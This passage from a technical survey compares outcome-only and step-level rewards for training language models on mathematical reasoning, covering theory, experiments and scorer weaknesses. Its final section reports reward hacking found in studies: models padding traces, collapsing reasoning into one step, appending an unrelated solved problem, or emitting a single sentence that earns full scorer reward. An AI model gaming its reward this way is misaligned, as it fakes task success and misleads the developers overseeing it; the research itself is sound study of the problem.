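Models can learn well even when many of the rewards are randomly wrong. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Other models are less robust to wrong rewards, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%.

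A checker's systematic mistakes depend on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword, which a model can learn to produce. Gupta and Joshi cite Egashira and colleagues, who trained models on arithmetic with deliberately flawed checkers. With an accurate checker, the model got 85.6% of the problems right. When the checker also rewarded wrong responses containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When it rewarded responses that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

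The damage depended on how often the model used the trigger at the start and how much extra reward the trigger brought. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because correct answers still earned more reward.

These results can't be applied directly to hidden errors. In the experiments, the checker accepted wrong answers, so the damage was visible in the accuracy figures. A model that learned to reach right answers through invalid reasoning would keep its accuracy, and only someone who read the steps would notice.

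Helff and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi also cover, give a closer example. They used logic puzzles meant to teach a model to find a general rule that explains how some examples are labelled, but the checker tests only whether the model's output gives the right labels. Models trained with RLVR learned to pass the checker by listing the labels one by one without finding a rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

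The puzzles allowed this because one trick worked on many of them, whereas the rhombus assumption would fail on most other problems. Multiple-choice questions and memorised answers also let invalid methods earn rewards. Final-answer training is therefore most likely to teach sound reasoning when wrong methods rarely give the right answer and the problems are varied enough to expose them.

### Recovering step rewards from outcomes

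Theorists have studied the narrower question of how much more data a learner needs if it sees only outcomes. They usually measure success by the expected reward of the learned policy, the rule by which a system chooses its next step, and their theorems do not count hidden errors. If the reward depends only on the answer, a policy can be optimal even if many of its traces are faulty.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider offline learning, in which the learner has a fixed set of past attempts and can't collect more. They assume that every step has a true reward and that the outcome is the sum of these rewards. A learner with outcome data can then proceed as follows:

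1. Split the attempts into two halves.
2. In the first half, find the step rewards whose sums best match the recorded outcomes.
3. Use these estimates to fill in the missing step rewards in the second half.
4. Train on the second half with any method designed for step rewards.

A small example shows why the second stage can work. Suppose a task has two steps, the first a choice between A and B and the second between C and D. The outcomes are 0.9 for A then C, 0.5 for A then D, and 0.5 for B then C. Choosing A over B and choosing C over D must therefore each add 0.4. The learner can work out that B then D would give 0.1 without having seen that combination or any step label.

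For attempts with H steps, Jia and colleagues prove that the error in estimating a policy's expected reward is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C log(M/δ) / N)

where N is the number of attempts, M is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the allowed chance of failure and C measures coverage. To keep the error fixed, N has to grow with the cube of H. This is a polynomial cost, far lower than an exponential one that doubles with every extra step.

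Coverage means that the old attempts include the situations the new policy will reach and the choices it will make there. C is the largest ratio between how often the new policy makes a choice in a situation and how often that choice appears in that situation in the old data. Suppose there are 20 steps with two options each, and earlier choices don't affect later ones. If each option appears half the time in the data and the new policy always takes the better one, C is 2. The corresponding ratio for the whole sequence of choices is 2²⁰, or about a million. Jia and colleagues show that the smaller ratio is enough, even when the data include scores only for outcomes.

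The full benefit may not extend to language models. If a "situation" is all the text written so far, two different solutions never share their final situation, and C becomes as large as the ratio for whole solutions. The result is more useful if different texts can count as the same situation, for example when they establish the same facts.

The recovered rewards are also limited by the outcomes they are derived from. In the face-mask example, the sentence "there are 2 days in a day" did not prevent a right answer. If such sentences never affected the outcome, the procedure would have no basis for giving them a low reward.

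### What a step adds to the chance of success

Step scores based on continuations, such as those from *Math-Shepherd*, estimate the chance of a right answer after a step, which theorists call a Q-function. In the same paper, Jia and colleagues prove that using Q-functions as step rewards in training can give poor results. The advantage function, which measures how much better a choice is than what the policy would do on average, is safe to use.

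Suppose a solver has a 0.5 chance of success before it begins. In one solution, its chances after each of the three steps are 0.9, 0.9 and 0, so it fails. In another, they are 0.1, 0.1 and 1, so it succeeds. Adding up these chances gives the failed solution 1.8 and the successful one 1.2. Adding up the change at each step instead gives −0.5 and +0.5, which ranks them correctly.

An advantage of this kind still measures progress towards the right answer, not whether the step is correct.

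### When outcomes become much harder to learn from

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how many extra attempts are needed to learn from outcomes alone. They again assume that the outcome is a sum of step rewards plus random noise. For a task with H steps, the number of attempts needed grows with H⁴, and they prove that no method can do better. For learning from step rewards, they cite an earlier lower bound that grows with H³. Learning from outcomes alone therefore takes about H times as many attempts, or 20 times as many for a 20-step task, ignoring constants and logarithms.

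Learning can take far more attempts if the outcome counts as a success only when every step succeeds. A lock with 20 two-way switches has about a million combinations. Someone who hears a click for each correct switch can find the right combination quickly, but someone who learns only whether the lock opens may have to try a large share of them. Ren and Xie prove that in this case the number of attempts can grow as fast as 2^H, where H is the number of steps, even with good coverage. Their bound implies that a learner facing 20 steps could need more than 260,000 attempts to get close to the best policy.

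One wrong step makes a mathematical derivation invalid, so a derivation is more like the lock than like a sum. But the exponential result describes a worst case in which the data rarely contain a success. A language model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake in about 36% of its attempts, which gives it many successes to learn from. This may be why final-answer training works better on models that are already fairly good at a task.

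In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study learners that can make new attempts during training. They give a method for which the number of attempts needed grows with H³, where H is the number of steps in each attempt, under three conditions. A single distribution of situations and choices must cover everything the candidate policies might do, the learner's set of candidate functions must contain nearly correct ones, and a richer set must represent the intermediate calculations. The number of attempts also depends on how good that coverage is.

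The offline approach, which estimates the step rewards first and then trains on them, can fail here. Chen and colleagues show that a learner with a wrong estimate may keep exploring where its attempts reveal nothing useful, and never correct the estimate. Their method updates its estimates of the rewards and of future success together.

They also construct a task with only two steps, whose rewards depend on d unknown numbers. Learning it from step rewards takes an amount of data that grows with d², while learning it from outcomes alone takes an amount that grows exponentially in d. This is true even though the learner is given in advance how its choices lead from one situation to the next. Difficulty can therefore come from the form of the reward as well as from the length of the task.

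### Learning to check a solution

The theorems above concern learning to act. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), considers how many labelled examples it takes to train a verifier, which reads a finished solution and predicts whether its answer is right. Guo claims that for solutions with n steps, outcome labels require about n / ln n times as many examples as step labels, or about 6.7 times as many at 20 steps. For the average MATH solution, with 14.3 steps, the formula gives 5.4, and Guo reports a measured ratio of 4.8.

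The claim is compatible with the result of Jia and colleagues, since n / ln n grows more slowly than n and is therefore well within a polynomial factor. It also concerns a different task, because a model that verifies solutions well can't necessarily produce them. And it compares the number of examples, not labels. A 20-step solution has 20 step labels but one outcome label, so a developer who needed 6.7 times fewer examples with step labels would still need about three times as many labels.

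The ratio requires a condition Guo calls chain non-redundancy, under which different solvers can produce the same answers through different steps. Without it, the steps would give the verifier no information beyond what the answers provide.

The theorem as printed does not imply the ratio, because its upper limit on the error with step labels and its lower limit on the error with outcome labels differ only by a logarithmic factor. Guo also concedes that the limits are too loose to be informative at practical training sizes. The measured ratio is thus better evidence than the theorem, though one ratio on one benchmark can't confirm the formula.

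### Teaching a checker with outcome rewards

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model learned to find wrong steps without training on any step labels. In the paper's method, TIPS, the model reads a solution it did not write, writes out its reasoning, labels each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the final answer is right. GRPO rewards it only for the prediction about the answer.

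The idea is that careful checking of the steps makes this prediction more accurate, so training reinforces the checking. Fan and colleagues derive a lower limit on how much information the written thoughts must contain about the correctness of the steps:

information about steps ≥ initial uncertainty − uncertainty from wrong verdicts − remaining uncertainty

The initial uncertainty is how unsure the model is about the outcome before it writes anything. The next term grows with the model's rate of wrong predictions. The remaining uncertainty is how unsure someone would be about the outcome after learning which steps were valid.

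Suppose the initial uncertainty about the answer is 0.9 bits and the model's predictions are wrong 5% of the time, which accounts for about 0.29 bits. If knowing the steps leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty, the model's thoughts must contain at least 0.51 bits of information about the steps. If it leaves 0.7 bits, the calculated minimum is below zero, so the thoughts aren't guaranteed to contain any information about the steps. Outcome training is therefore only sure to teach step checking when the validity of the steps nearly determines the answer, and hidden errors weaken that link.

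In mathematics, training on 3,200 solutions labelled only by outcome raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's ProcessBench F1 from 60.3 to 85.2, above the 78.3 scored by Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM. The same kind of training raised a related model's F1 by 13.9 points when it wrote out its thoughts, but by only 0.7 points when Fan and colleagues had it give its labels without them.

The ability to choose right answers changed much less. In a best-of-8 test, the 4-billion-parameter model chose a right answer 72.8% of the time before training and 73.3% afterwards. A test of final answers alone would have missed nearly all of its improvement at finding wrong steps.

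On tasks where a model uses tools or searches for information, training raised average accuracy at locating the first error by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the model. One model became worse on one of the four sets of tasks. Fan and colleagues explain that a model can fail these tasks by omitting a necessary action, so there may be no clearly wrong step to find.

Even in mathematics, models that got better at judging final answers did not always get better at checking the steps. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its predictions about final answers improved quickly, but its ProcessBench F1 peaked early and then fell. A version that had first learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both. Fan and colleagues suspect that the first model found a shortcut for recognising solutions with wrong answers without working out where they go wrong. They suggest stopping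 training when verdict accuracy levels off and responses start to get shorter, both of which a developer can observe without step labels.

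## Two training experiments that measured answers and steps together

Wen and colleagues found better reasoning after training on final answers, but they had no model trained on step scores for comparison. Two experiments from 2026 used step-level rewards and measured both the answers and the reasoning traces. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) found that a very small model trained with step rewards got more answers right but reasoned worse. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained larger models and report that both answers and reasoning improved.

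### Rewards for matching a reference solution

Palandye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K. They used GRPO with five solutions per problem and changed only the reward between runs. Their process reward is:

R_process = correct steps / total steps

A step is correct if it matches a calculation in GSM8K's human-written solution. To discourage padding, the researchers subtract a penalty when a trace has more than 1.5 times as many steps as that solution. The outcome reward, R_outcome, is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Three further runs used a weighted sum:

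R = λ × R_process + (1 − λ) × R_outcome

with λ set to 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1.

This process reward checks numbers, whereas DeepMind's and OpenAI's annotators judged the reasoning. In the face-mask example, both calculations were right, so the sentence "there are 2 days in a day" would not lower the model's reward if the reference solution had the same two calculations.

A correct solution can also lose marks. In one GSM8K problem, used as a sample by the model-testing toolkit EvalScope, the task is to find how much Janet earns from selling duck eggs. The reference solution calculates 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs and then 9 × 2 = 18 dollars. A model could instead calculate 3 + 4 = 7, 16 − 7 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18, but it would score only 2/3 because the reference solution has no 7.

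Janet's problem also shows that the process reward covers the final answer. The last reference calculation gives the final answer, 18, and GSM8K solutions usually end this way. If a trace has as many steps as the reference, the last step accounts for half the reward on a two-step problem and a quarter on a four-step one. The average over the test problems is about 32%. "Process-only" training therefore gives the model more information than outcome-only training does, because it rewards the intermediate results as well as the right answer.

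### More right answers, fewer valid traces

The table combines the two sets of results. The researchers measured answers on all 1,319 test problems but examined traces on only 45 of them, split equally among easy, medium and hard problems. They did not report trace measures for two of the mixtures.

| Training reward | Right answers (%) | Valid traces | Steps beyond the reference | Share of steps that match |
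|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.13 | 0.56 | 3.00 | 0.79 |
| Outcome only | 53.75 | 0.40 | 3.64 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 process + 0.9 outcome | 49.30 | – | – | – |
| 0.5 process + 0.5 outcome | 57.40 | – | – | – |
| 0.9 process + 0.1 outcome | 61.10 | 0.60 | 3.49 | 0.84 |
| Process only | 63.73 | 0.22 | 6.49 | 0.64 |

A trace is valid here if it has no contradictions, invalid transformations or unsupported jumps. In Palandye and colleagues' table, the process-only model wrote 10 valid traces out of 45, compared with 18 for the outcome-only model, and its traces were furthest from the reference length. Yet they write in their abstract that process-only training gave higher step validity than outcome-only training and traces closer to the reference length.

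It also had the lowest share of matching steps, even though its training rewarded that share. This result could be due to chance in a sample of 45, or the training and the evaluation may have counted steps differently.

The process-only figure of 63.73% also needs checking. Palandye and colleagues take their accuracy figures from what the training software records as mean reward. If the software used each run's own reward during testing, the process-only figure would be an average step score. The researchers describe it as final-answer accuracy, but 63.73% of 1,319 problems is 840.6, and a count of correct answers should be a whole number. The outcome-only and untrained figures do match whole numbers, 709 and 437. The mismatch could be a misprint, but until someone explains it, the ten-point lead is less certain.

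The outcome-only result is at least plausible. *Algorithm Baselines*, from the documentation for verl, the same training software, lists 56.7% for an instruction-tuned version of this model after training with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. The untrained model's 33.13% is a poor baseline because that model had to answer without writing any steps, so some of each trained model's gain may come from writing out its reasoning.

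### From wrong derivations to contradictions

Palandye and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort the mistakes in the 45 problems by type. The outcome-only model mostly made derivation and arithmetic errors. In a problem about how much crepe paper would go around a rectangle of 20 by 15 feet, it calculated the area, 300 square feet, instead of the perimeter, 70 feet. The process-only model solved this problem but contradicted itself more often overall. It repeated steps and sometimes left the right calculation before returning to it.

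The researchers suggest that longer traces cause the contradictions, and a rough calculation supports this. If the reference solutions in the sample average 4.5 steps, the outcome-only model wrote about 8 steps per problem and the process-only model about 11. If each step is equally likely to introduce a flaw and 40% of the 8-step traces are valid, about 29% of the 11-step traces should be valid. Length alone could then account for more than half of the fall from 40% to 22%.

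The length penalty did not prevent this. Even on an 11-step problem, a model can add only five steps before the penalty applies, and the process-only model added 6.49 on average.

Palandye and colleagues did not cross-tabulate answers and traces, so it is unclear how many of the right answers had faulty traces. Their CoT-Pass@1 measure counts only final answers, unlike the similarly named measure that Wen and colleagues used. At most 22% of the process-only model's solutions and 40% of the outcome-only model's could have been sound, because only those shares had valid traces.

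If the models had been as accurate on the 45 problems as on the full test, at least 42% of the process-only model's solutions would have had hidden errors, compared with at least 14% for the outcome-only model. The true figures are probably lower, because both models probably got fewer of the 45 problems right. A third of those problems need six or more steps, compared with 11% of the full test. Still, errors seem to have moved more than decreased, since the model with more right answers wrote fewer valid traces.

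The evidence for this is weak. The gap of eight valid traces is about 1.9 standard errors, and GPT-4o's judgements may differ from a person's. The experiment included only one run of each kind of training, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between runs. A model this small may also respond to rewards differently from a larger one.

### Mixing the two rewards

The mixture with 90% process reward had the most valid traces of the four models measured, 27 out of 45. Its accuracy was only 2.6 points below the process-only model's. The difference in valid traces between these two models is about four standard errors, so the choice of problems is unlikely to explain it, though a second training run might give a different result.

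GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group of solutions, so a 10% weight on the answer can have the same effect as a full weight. Suppose five solutions all have a process score of 0.5, and only one has the right answer. With the 0.9/0.1 mixture, that solution gets a reward of 0.55 and the others get 0.45. After normalisation, their advantages are +2 and −0.5, the same as if only the answer counted.

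The same effect could harm the mixture with 10% process reward, which did worse than outcome-only training. Suppose all five solutions are right, but one uses a valid method that differs from the reference solution's. Outcome-only training would leave the model unchanged. With the 0.1/0.9 mixture, the unusual solution gets a slightly lower reward, which normalisation turns into an advantage of −2, so the model learns to avoid a correct method.

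In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) study how GRPO handles sums of rewards. When GRPO compares two solutions on two yes-or-no rewards and one solution earns neither, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. They also found that when one reward is much easier to earn, models often pursue it regardless of the weights. They propose normalising each reward separately before adding them, or giving the easier reward only when the solution has also earned the harder one. Under the second rule, step matches would count only in solutions with the right answer.

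These accounts do not fully explain why the 0.1/0.9 mixture did badly. If matching the reference steps came at the expense of the answer, process-only training should have done even worse, but it had the highest reported accuracy. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two rewards conflicted. The 4.5-point gap could also be chance, since each mixture was run only once.

Other ways of combining outcome and process scores have had mixed results. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes an earlier method by Zou and colleagues that uses the same weighted sum, with a PRM's average step score as the process part. *Beyond Correctness* tested this method on three models, and all three gave fewer right answers than they did with outcome-only GRPO. Average accuracy fell from 49.9% to 47.3% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 23.6% to 15.7% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

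The same researchers got better results when they used the PRM only as the filter described earlier, to drop solutions with right answers but low step scores, and rewarded only the final answer. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 51.7% accuracy. Claude judged 6% of its right answers to have flawed reasoning, compared with 8% after ordinary GRPO. If those rates apply to all the test problems, hidden errors fell from about 4.0% to 3.1% of solutions, and wrong answers also fell. Both reductions are small, and the estimate of hidden errors depends on Claude's judgement.

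Mixing outcome and process supervision can also work when the required steps are well defined. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (Lee, Yates and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to assess whether a gene causes a disease. The model had to send the right articles to the right specialist models and then give a verdict. Outcome-only training gave an accuracy of 0.732 and an F1 of 0.392 for choosing the right specialist and article. An equal mixture of the two kinds of supervision gave 0.750 and 0.520. The gain in accuracy is only four of the 220 test cases, so the benefit was mostly in choosing specialists and articles. The F1 score doesn't measure whether the model reasoned correctly about the evidence it consulted.

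### Rubric points for individual steps

Xie and colleagues began with *Rubrics as Rewards* (RaR), a method in which a judge marks a solution against a list of criteria and gives it one overall score. Their version assigns points to the steps that earned them. They trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on about 16,000 mathematics problems. GPT-5 wrote a rubric for each problem by comparing right and wrong solutions.

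One problem gives x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4 and asks for xy + 1/(xy). Its rubric has three expected steps: multiply the equations to get 12, expand the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy), and conclude that the answer is 10. It also lists a mistake to avoid (leaving out the 2) and a bonus for reaching the answer without solving for x and y separately. The last expected step contains the final answer, so these step rewards, like those of Palandye and colleagues, partly depend on getting the answer right.

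The reward for each step works as follows:

1. A language model judges whether the solution meets each criterion and which step the criterion applies to.
2. The expected steps share 0.8 points, the listed mistakes share −1 point and the bonuses share 1 point. In this example, each expected step is worth about 0.27.
3. The method adds up the points for each step and compares them with the points for the same-numbered step in the other solutions to the problem, using GRPO's formula.
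4. It adds the result to the solution's ordinary advantage, which depends on the final answer and a small reward for formatting.

Suppose eight solutions all multiply the equations correctly in step 1, so they earn the same points and step 1 gets no adjustment. In step 2, seven expand the product correctly and one leaves out the 2. The faulty step gets an adjustment of −2.65, and the seven correct ones get +0.38 each.

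This lets training discourage a hidden error. If half of the solutions in a group have the right answer, each of those solutions gets an advantage of about +1. A faulty step with an adjustment of −2.65 would have a total of −1.65, while the sound steps around it would keep a positive total. The method depends on solutions being divided in similar ways, because step 2 in one solution may correspond to step 3 in another.

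When Xie and colleagues removed the comparison between solutions, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 72.53% to 56.76%, and the model put all its reasoning into one step that collected every point. Combining the rubric and answer rewards into one score before assigning it to steps reduced accuracy only to 72.06%.

The judge was reasonably reliable, agreeing with two of the researchers on 89.3% of 664 criteria. When both sides named a relevant step, they chose the same one 80.7% of the time, so about one in five points may go to the wrong step.

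### Thirty problems from AIME 2025

The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 68.96% on the six benchmarks when trained with whole-solution rubric scores and 72.53% when trained with step-wise scores. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 73.06% and 75.81%, respectively. To see whether the reasoning also improved, Xie and colleagues took one solution to each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems from each version of the smaller model and had a language model judge every step.

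| Model | Steps judged correct (%) | Right answer, all steps correct | Right answer, faulty step | Wrong answer, all steps correct | Wrong answer, faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 22 |
| Whole-solution rubric scores | 80.8 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| Step-wise rubric scores | 85.2 | 14 | 0 | 3 | 13 |

The second row has only 29 solutions because the researchers could not separate one solution into steps. Between the two rubric methods, sound solutions rose from 34.5% to 46.7% and hidden errors fell from two to none. Taken at face value, hidden errors decreased and wrong answers did not increase.

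But the numbers are far too small to establish it. The two rubric methods produced 26 right answers, two of which had faulty steps. If those two were randomly distributed among the 26, both would come from the whole-solution method about 20% of the time. A model that used faulty reasoning in 19% of its right answers would still produce 14 sound ones in a row about 5% of the time. The rise in sound solutions is also less than one standard error.

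AIME scores also vary a lot between attempts. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that accuracy on small mathematics benchmarks had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points across random seeds. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) recorded scores between 30% and 70% for a single model in repeated runs on AIME 2025. Xie and colleagues reduced this variation in answer accuracy by averaging over 32 attempts per problem, which gave 43.23% with whole-solution scores and 49.06% with step-wise scores, but they judged the steps in only one attempt.

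The judge may also have missed errors. In 11 of the solutions, it marked every step correct although the answer was wrong. Some of these may have run out of space before reaching an answer, but others probably contain a mistake the judge missed. Mistakes behind right answers tend to be harder to spot, so the count of zero hidden errors may be too low. The judge also treated earlier steps as correct when assessing each new one, so a step that followed logically from a mistake could pass.

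Xie and colleagues also judged a much larger sample from the model before training, 1,000 solutions to training problems, and sorted nearly all of them into the same four groups. Of the 388 solutions with right answers, 194 had at least one faulty step, a trace error of 50%. On AIME, none of the same model's four right answers came from a solution with a faulty step. Repeating the larger count after each kind of training would give a far better estimate of how hidden errors changed.

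Part of the improvement in answers came from fewer solutions getting stuck in loops of self-correction, where the model repeats steps or restarts the work. Across 960 attempts at AIME 2025, this happened in 48.1% of solutions from the model trained on whole-solution scores and 26.5% of those from the model trained on step-wise scores. Among solutions without loops, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 53.4% and 52.8%. The step-wise model did better because it looped less often and recovered more often when it did. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the model's other reasoning became more accurate.

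### Why the two experiments disagree

Palandye and colleagues compared step rewards with answer rewards. Xie and colleagues instead compared two ways of using the same rubric, both of which scored the reasoning. Their AIME table includes no model trained on answers alone, so it can show only whether assigning rubric points to particular steps helps.

Xie and colleagues also always rewarded their models for the final answer, separately from the rubric points, so the closest match in the other experiment is the mixture with 90% process reward, not the process-only model. That mixture produced more right answers and more valid traces than outcome-only training, which agrees with the direction of their results. On this reading, the bad traces come from rewarding matched steps while giving too little weight to the final answer.

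The rewards also differed in content. A step could earn Palandye and colleagues' reward by containing the right number, even if it contradicted the previous step. The judge, by contrast, read the text and applied rubrics that gave credit for particular pieces of reasoning and subtracted points for known mistakes. This kind of reward is more likely to improve the argument as well as the calculations, but it needs a capable judge and rubrics from a much stronger model, whereas matching numbers needs only a program and worked solutions.

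Model size may also matter. The smallest model that Xie and colleagues trained has 16 times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-0.5B and may be better able to keep a long solution consistent. They used both kinds of rubric reward on models of two sizes but judged individual steps only for the smaller one, so their results do not show how size affects the quality of the traces.

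## How models exploit step scores during training

Step rewards led Palandye and colleagues' process-only model to pad its traces and one version of Xie and colleagues' model to put all its reasoning into a single step. Other researchers who studied such behaviour directly found that a model can often raise its step scores without making fewer mistakes, and that how it does so depends on how the training combines the scores.

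### Why training is harder on a scorer than selection

A PRM that chooses among finished solutions can only pick from what the generator already writes. Suppose one solution in 100 contains a trick that the PRM overrates. In a best-of-8 test, about 8% of problems will have at least one solution with the trick, so it can spoil the choice on at most about 8% of problems. In reinforcement learning, solutions with the trick tend to earn above-average rewards, so the generator uses it more often in the next round, and eventually nearly every solution may contain it.

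Liu and colleagues suggest that PRMs suffer from severe reward hacking because their rewards are noisy, possibly because there are too few step labels. More labels would help where the PRM scores a step incorrectly. But a model can also raise its reward by adding steps that the PRM scores correctly.

Suppose a solution has five steps, three of them correct, and a perfect PRM gives each correct step a score of 1 and each wrong step a score of 0. The model could add five true but trivial steps, such as restating the question, or delete the two wrong steps without replacing them.

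| Way of combining the scores | Original solution | Five true steps added | Two wrong steps deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Padding raises the sum and the mean, although the solution still contains the same two mistakes. It does not change the minimum or the product that OpenAI used to rank solutions. But deleting the wrong steps raises the minimum to 1, even if the remaining steps no longer lead to an answer.

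Averaging step scores also reduces the penalty for each mistake as a solution gets longer. One wrong step lowers the mean by 0.2 in a five-step solution but by only 0.05 in a 20-step solution.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Summation* that researchers typically choose among samples by their lowest step score, whereas standard reinforcement learning adds up the rewards that follow each step. The same PRM can therefore reward padding in training even if it doesn't in selection.

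### Three exploits in ScalePRM

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with several rewards and recorded how it exploited them. Their best PRM is itself a language model. It explains and judges each step in writing, then gives a verdict of yes or no on the whole solution. They used GRPO with 16 solutions per problem and four rewards:

- The verdict reward is 1 if the PRM accepts the solution and 0 if it doesn't.
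- The step-average reward is 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict.
- Selective advantage starts from the verdict reward. It keeps a positive advantage only on steps that the PRM marks correct and a negative one only on steps that it marks wrong, and sets the rest to zero.
- The global step reward gives each of a solution's K steps +1/K if it is correct and −1/K if it is wrong. Training normalises these rewards across all the steps in the group, adds them up from each step to the end, and mixes the result with the verdict's advantage at a weight of 20%.

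| Reward | What the model learned to do | Recorded change |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict, without format checks | Append a different problem that it could solve | With both PRMs, reward reached 1.0 within 50–100 training steps, and accuracy fell to nearly zero |
| Step average | Split simple operations into many steps | The solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39 |
| Selective advantage, without a step penalty | Write more and more steps | The step count rose throughout training |
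| Global step reward, without a step penalty | Put the whole solution into one step | The step count fell to one |

In one example of appending, the problem is to find how many minutes a walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. The correct answer is 204. The model calculated a walking speed of 2.5 kilometres per hour, gave that as its answer, and then multiplied a small matrix by −½, which was unrelated to the problem. The reward model gave the response the maximum score.

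Step scoring did not cause this exploit. An ORM that gave only a verdict failed in the same way, though not until about training step 400. Rahman and colleagues prevented the exploit with a format check that allows only one answer and no text after it.

The step-average reward did cause padding. In an example from Rahman and colleagues, the task is to sum the number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The model's solution had 19 steps at training step 80 and 39 steps at training step 270. Both solutions reach the right answer, 70, but the longer one mistakenly lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16 and discards it two steps later. Under the strict rule, the shorter solution counts as sound and the longer one as a hidden error, although one example can't show how often this happened.

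The reward gives the model little reason to avoid such a mistake. The step-average part of the reward is 0.379 with one wrong step in 19 and 0.390 with one in 39. If every solution in a group gets the same verdict, GRPO's normalisation magnifies this small difference of 0.011.

Selective advantage led to padding for another reason. As solutions grew longer, the PRM judged them less reliably and marked few steps as wrong. Training lowers a failed solution's probability only at the steps marked wrong, so a long one could receive little penalty.

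Rahman and colleagues attribute the collapse into one step to the division by K, the number of steps. A single correct step earns 1, whereas each correct step in a ten-step solution earns 1/10. But the rewards for those ten steps also add up to 1, so the division can't be the whole explanation. The normalisation matters too, because it subtracts the average step reward once for every step.

Suppose a group has two fully correct solutions, one with a single step and one with ten. The average reward over all 11 steps is about 0.18. Subtracting this average at every step leaves the one-step solution with 1 − 0.18 = 0.82 and the ten-step solution with 1 − 10 × 0.18, or about −0.82, at its first step. Dividing by the spread and weighting at 20% gives advantages of about +0.63 and −0.63. Training would therefore favour the one-step solution, though the ten-step solution is just as good.

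Cheng and colleagues saw the same collapse when they subtracted an average reward at every step, and they also attribute it to a penalty on solutions with more steps. Once a solution has only one step, a PRM's score can no longer be used to locate an error within it.

With format checks, the model trained on the verdict reward answered 47.4% of problems correctly on average across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a model rewarded for matching known answers. When averaged over 16 attempts per problem, the scores were 45.2% and 41.4%. On three of the benchmarks, selective advantage scored 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the verdict reward, and the step-average reward scored lowest.

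Surprisingly, the PRM's verdicts were a better reward than the true answers. This may be because the PRM rejects some right answers reached through faulty steps, which answer matching would reward. If so, hidden errors should also have become less common, but Rahman and colleagues tested only the trained models' final answers, so this explanation remains a guess.

### What the scorers respond to

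Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested PRMs from the Skywork series and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM trained with consensus filtering.

The first tests used edited versions of existing solutions. Rewording a solution, or changing its length without changing its logic, usually moved the score by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Edits that broke the logic had uneven effects. Inserting a false assumption lowered the average score from Qwen by 0.78, but the average from the larger Skywork PRM fell by only 0.15. Removing the question lowered the average by 0.07 for Qwen and 0.20 for Skywork, even though no one can tell whether a solution is right without knowing the question.

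The paper is inconsistent about one edit, which pairs a solution with an unrelated question. Its text describes Skywork as good at detecting the mismatch and Qwen as poor at it, but its table of averages shows a larger drop for Qwen.

Tiwari and colleagues then used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024 problems, with a PRM's score as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step.

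That sentence contains no mistake, so a PRM that looks for the first wrong step does not flag it. Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the solution's reward, so the model could maximise its reward by leaving out the mathematics.

To find out what the Skywork PRM had rewarded, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The model had averaged 0.246 before training, so they attribute 43% of the gain to style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but that doesn't show better reasoning, since almost none of the answers were right.

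Rewording had hardly changed the scores of ordinary solutions, but it cut the reward for the trained model's solutions by a quarter. During training, the model seems to have learned features of style that ordinary solutions rarely contain. A test on existing solutions would not have revealed this weakness.

Tiwari and colleagues say that current PRMs detect fluency rather than verify reasoning. That description is too strong for the Qwen PRM, whose score fell sharply when the researchers inserted false assumptions or changed the numbers in the question. The training results also come from an extreme case, a small model working on problems that were very hard for it. Its accuracy had little room to fall, and it had few right answers to learn from. A more capable model might have earned some of its reward by solving problems.

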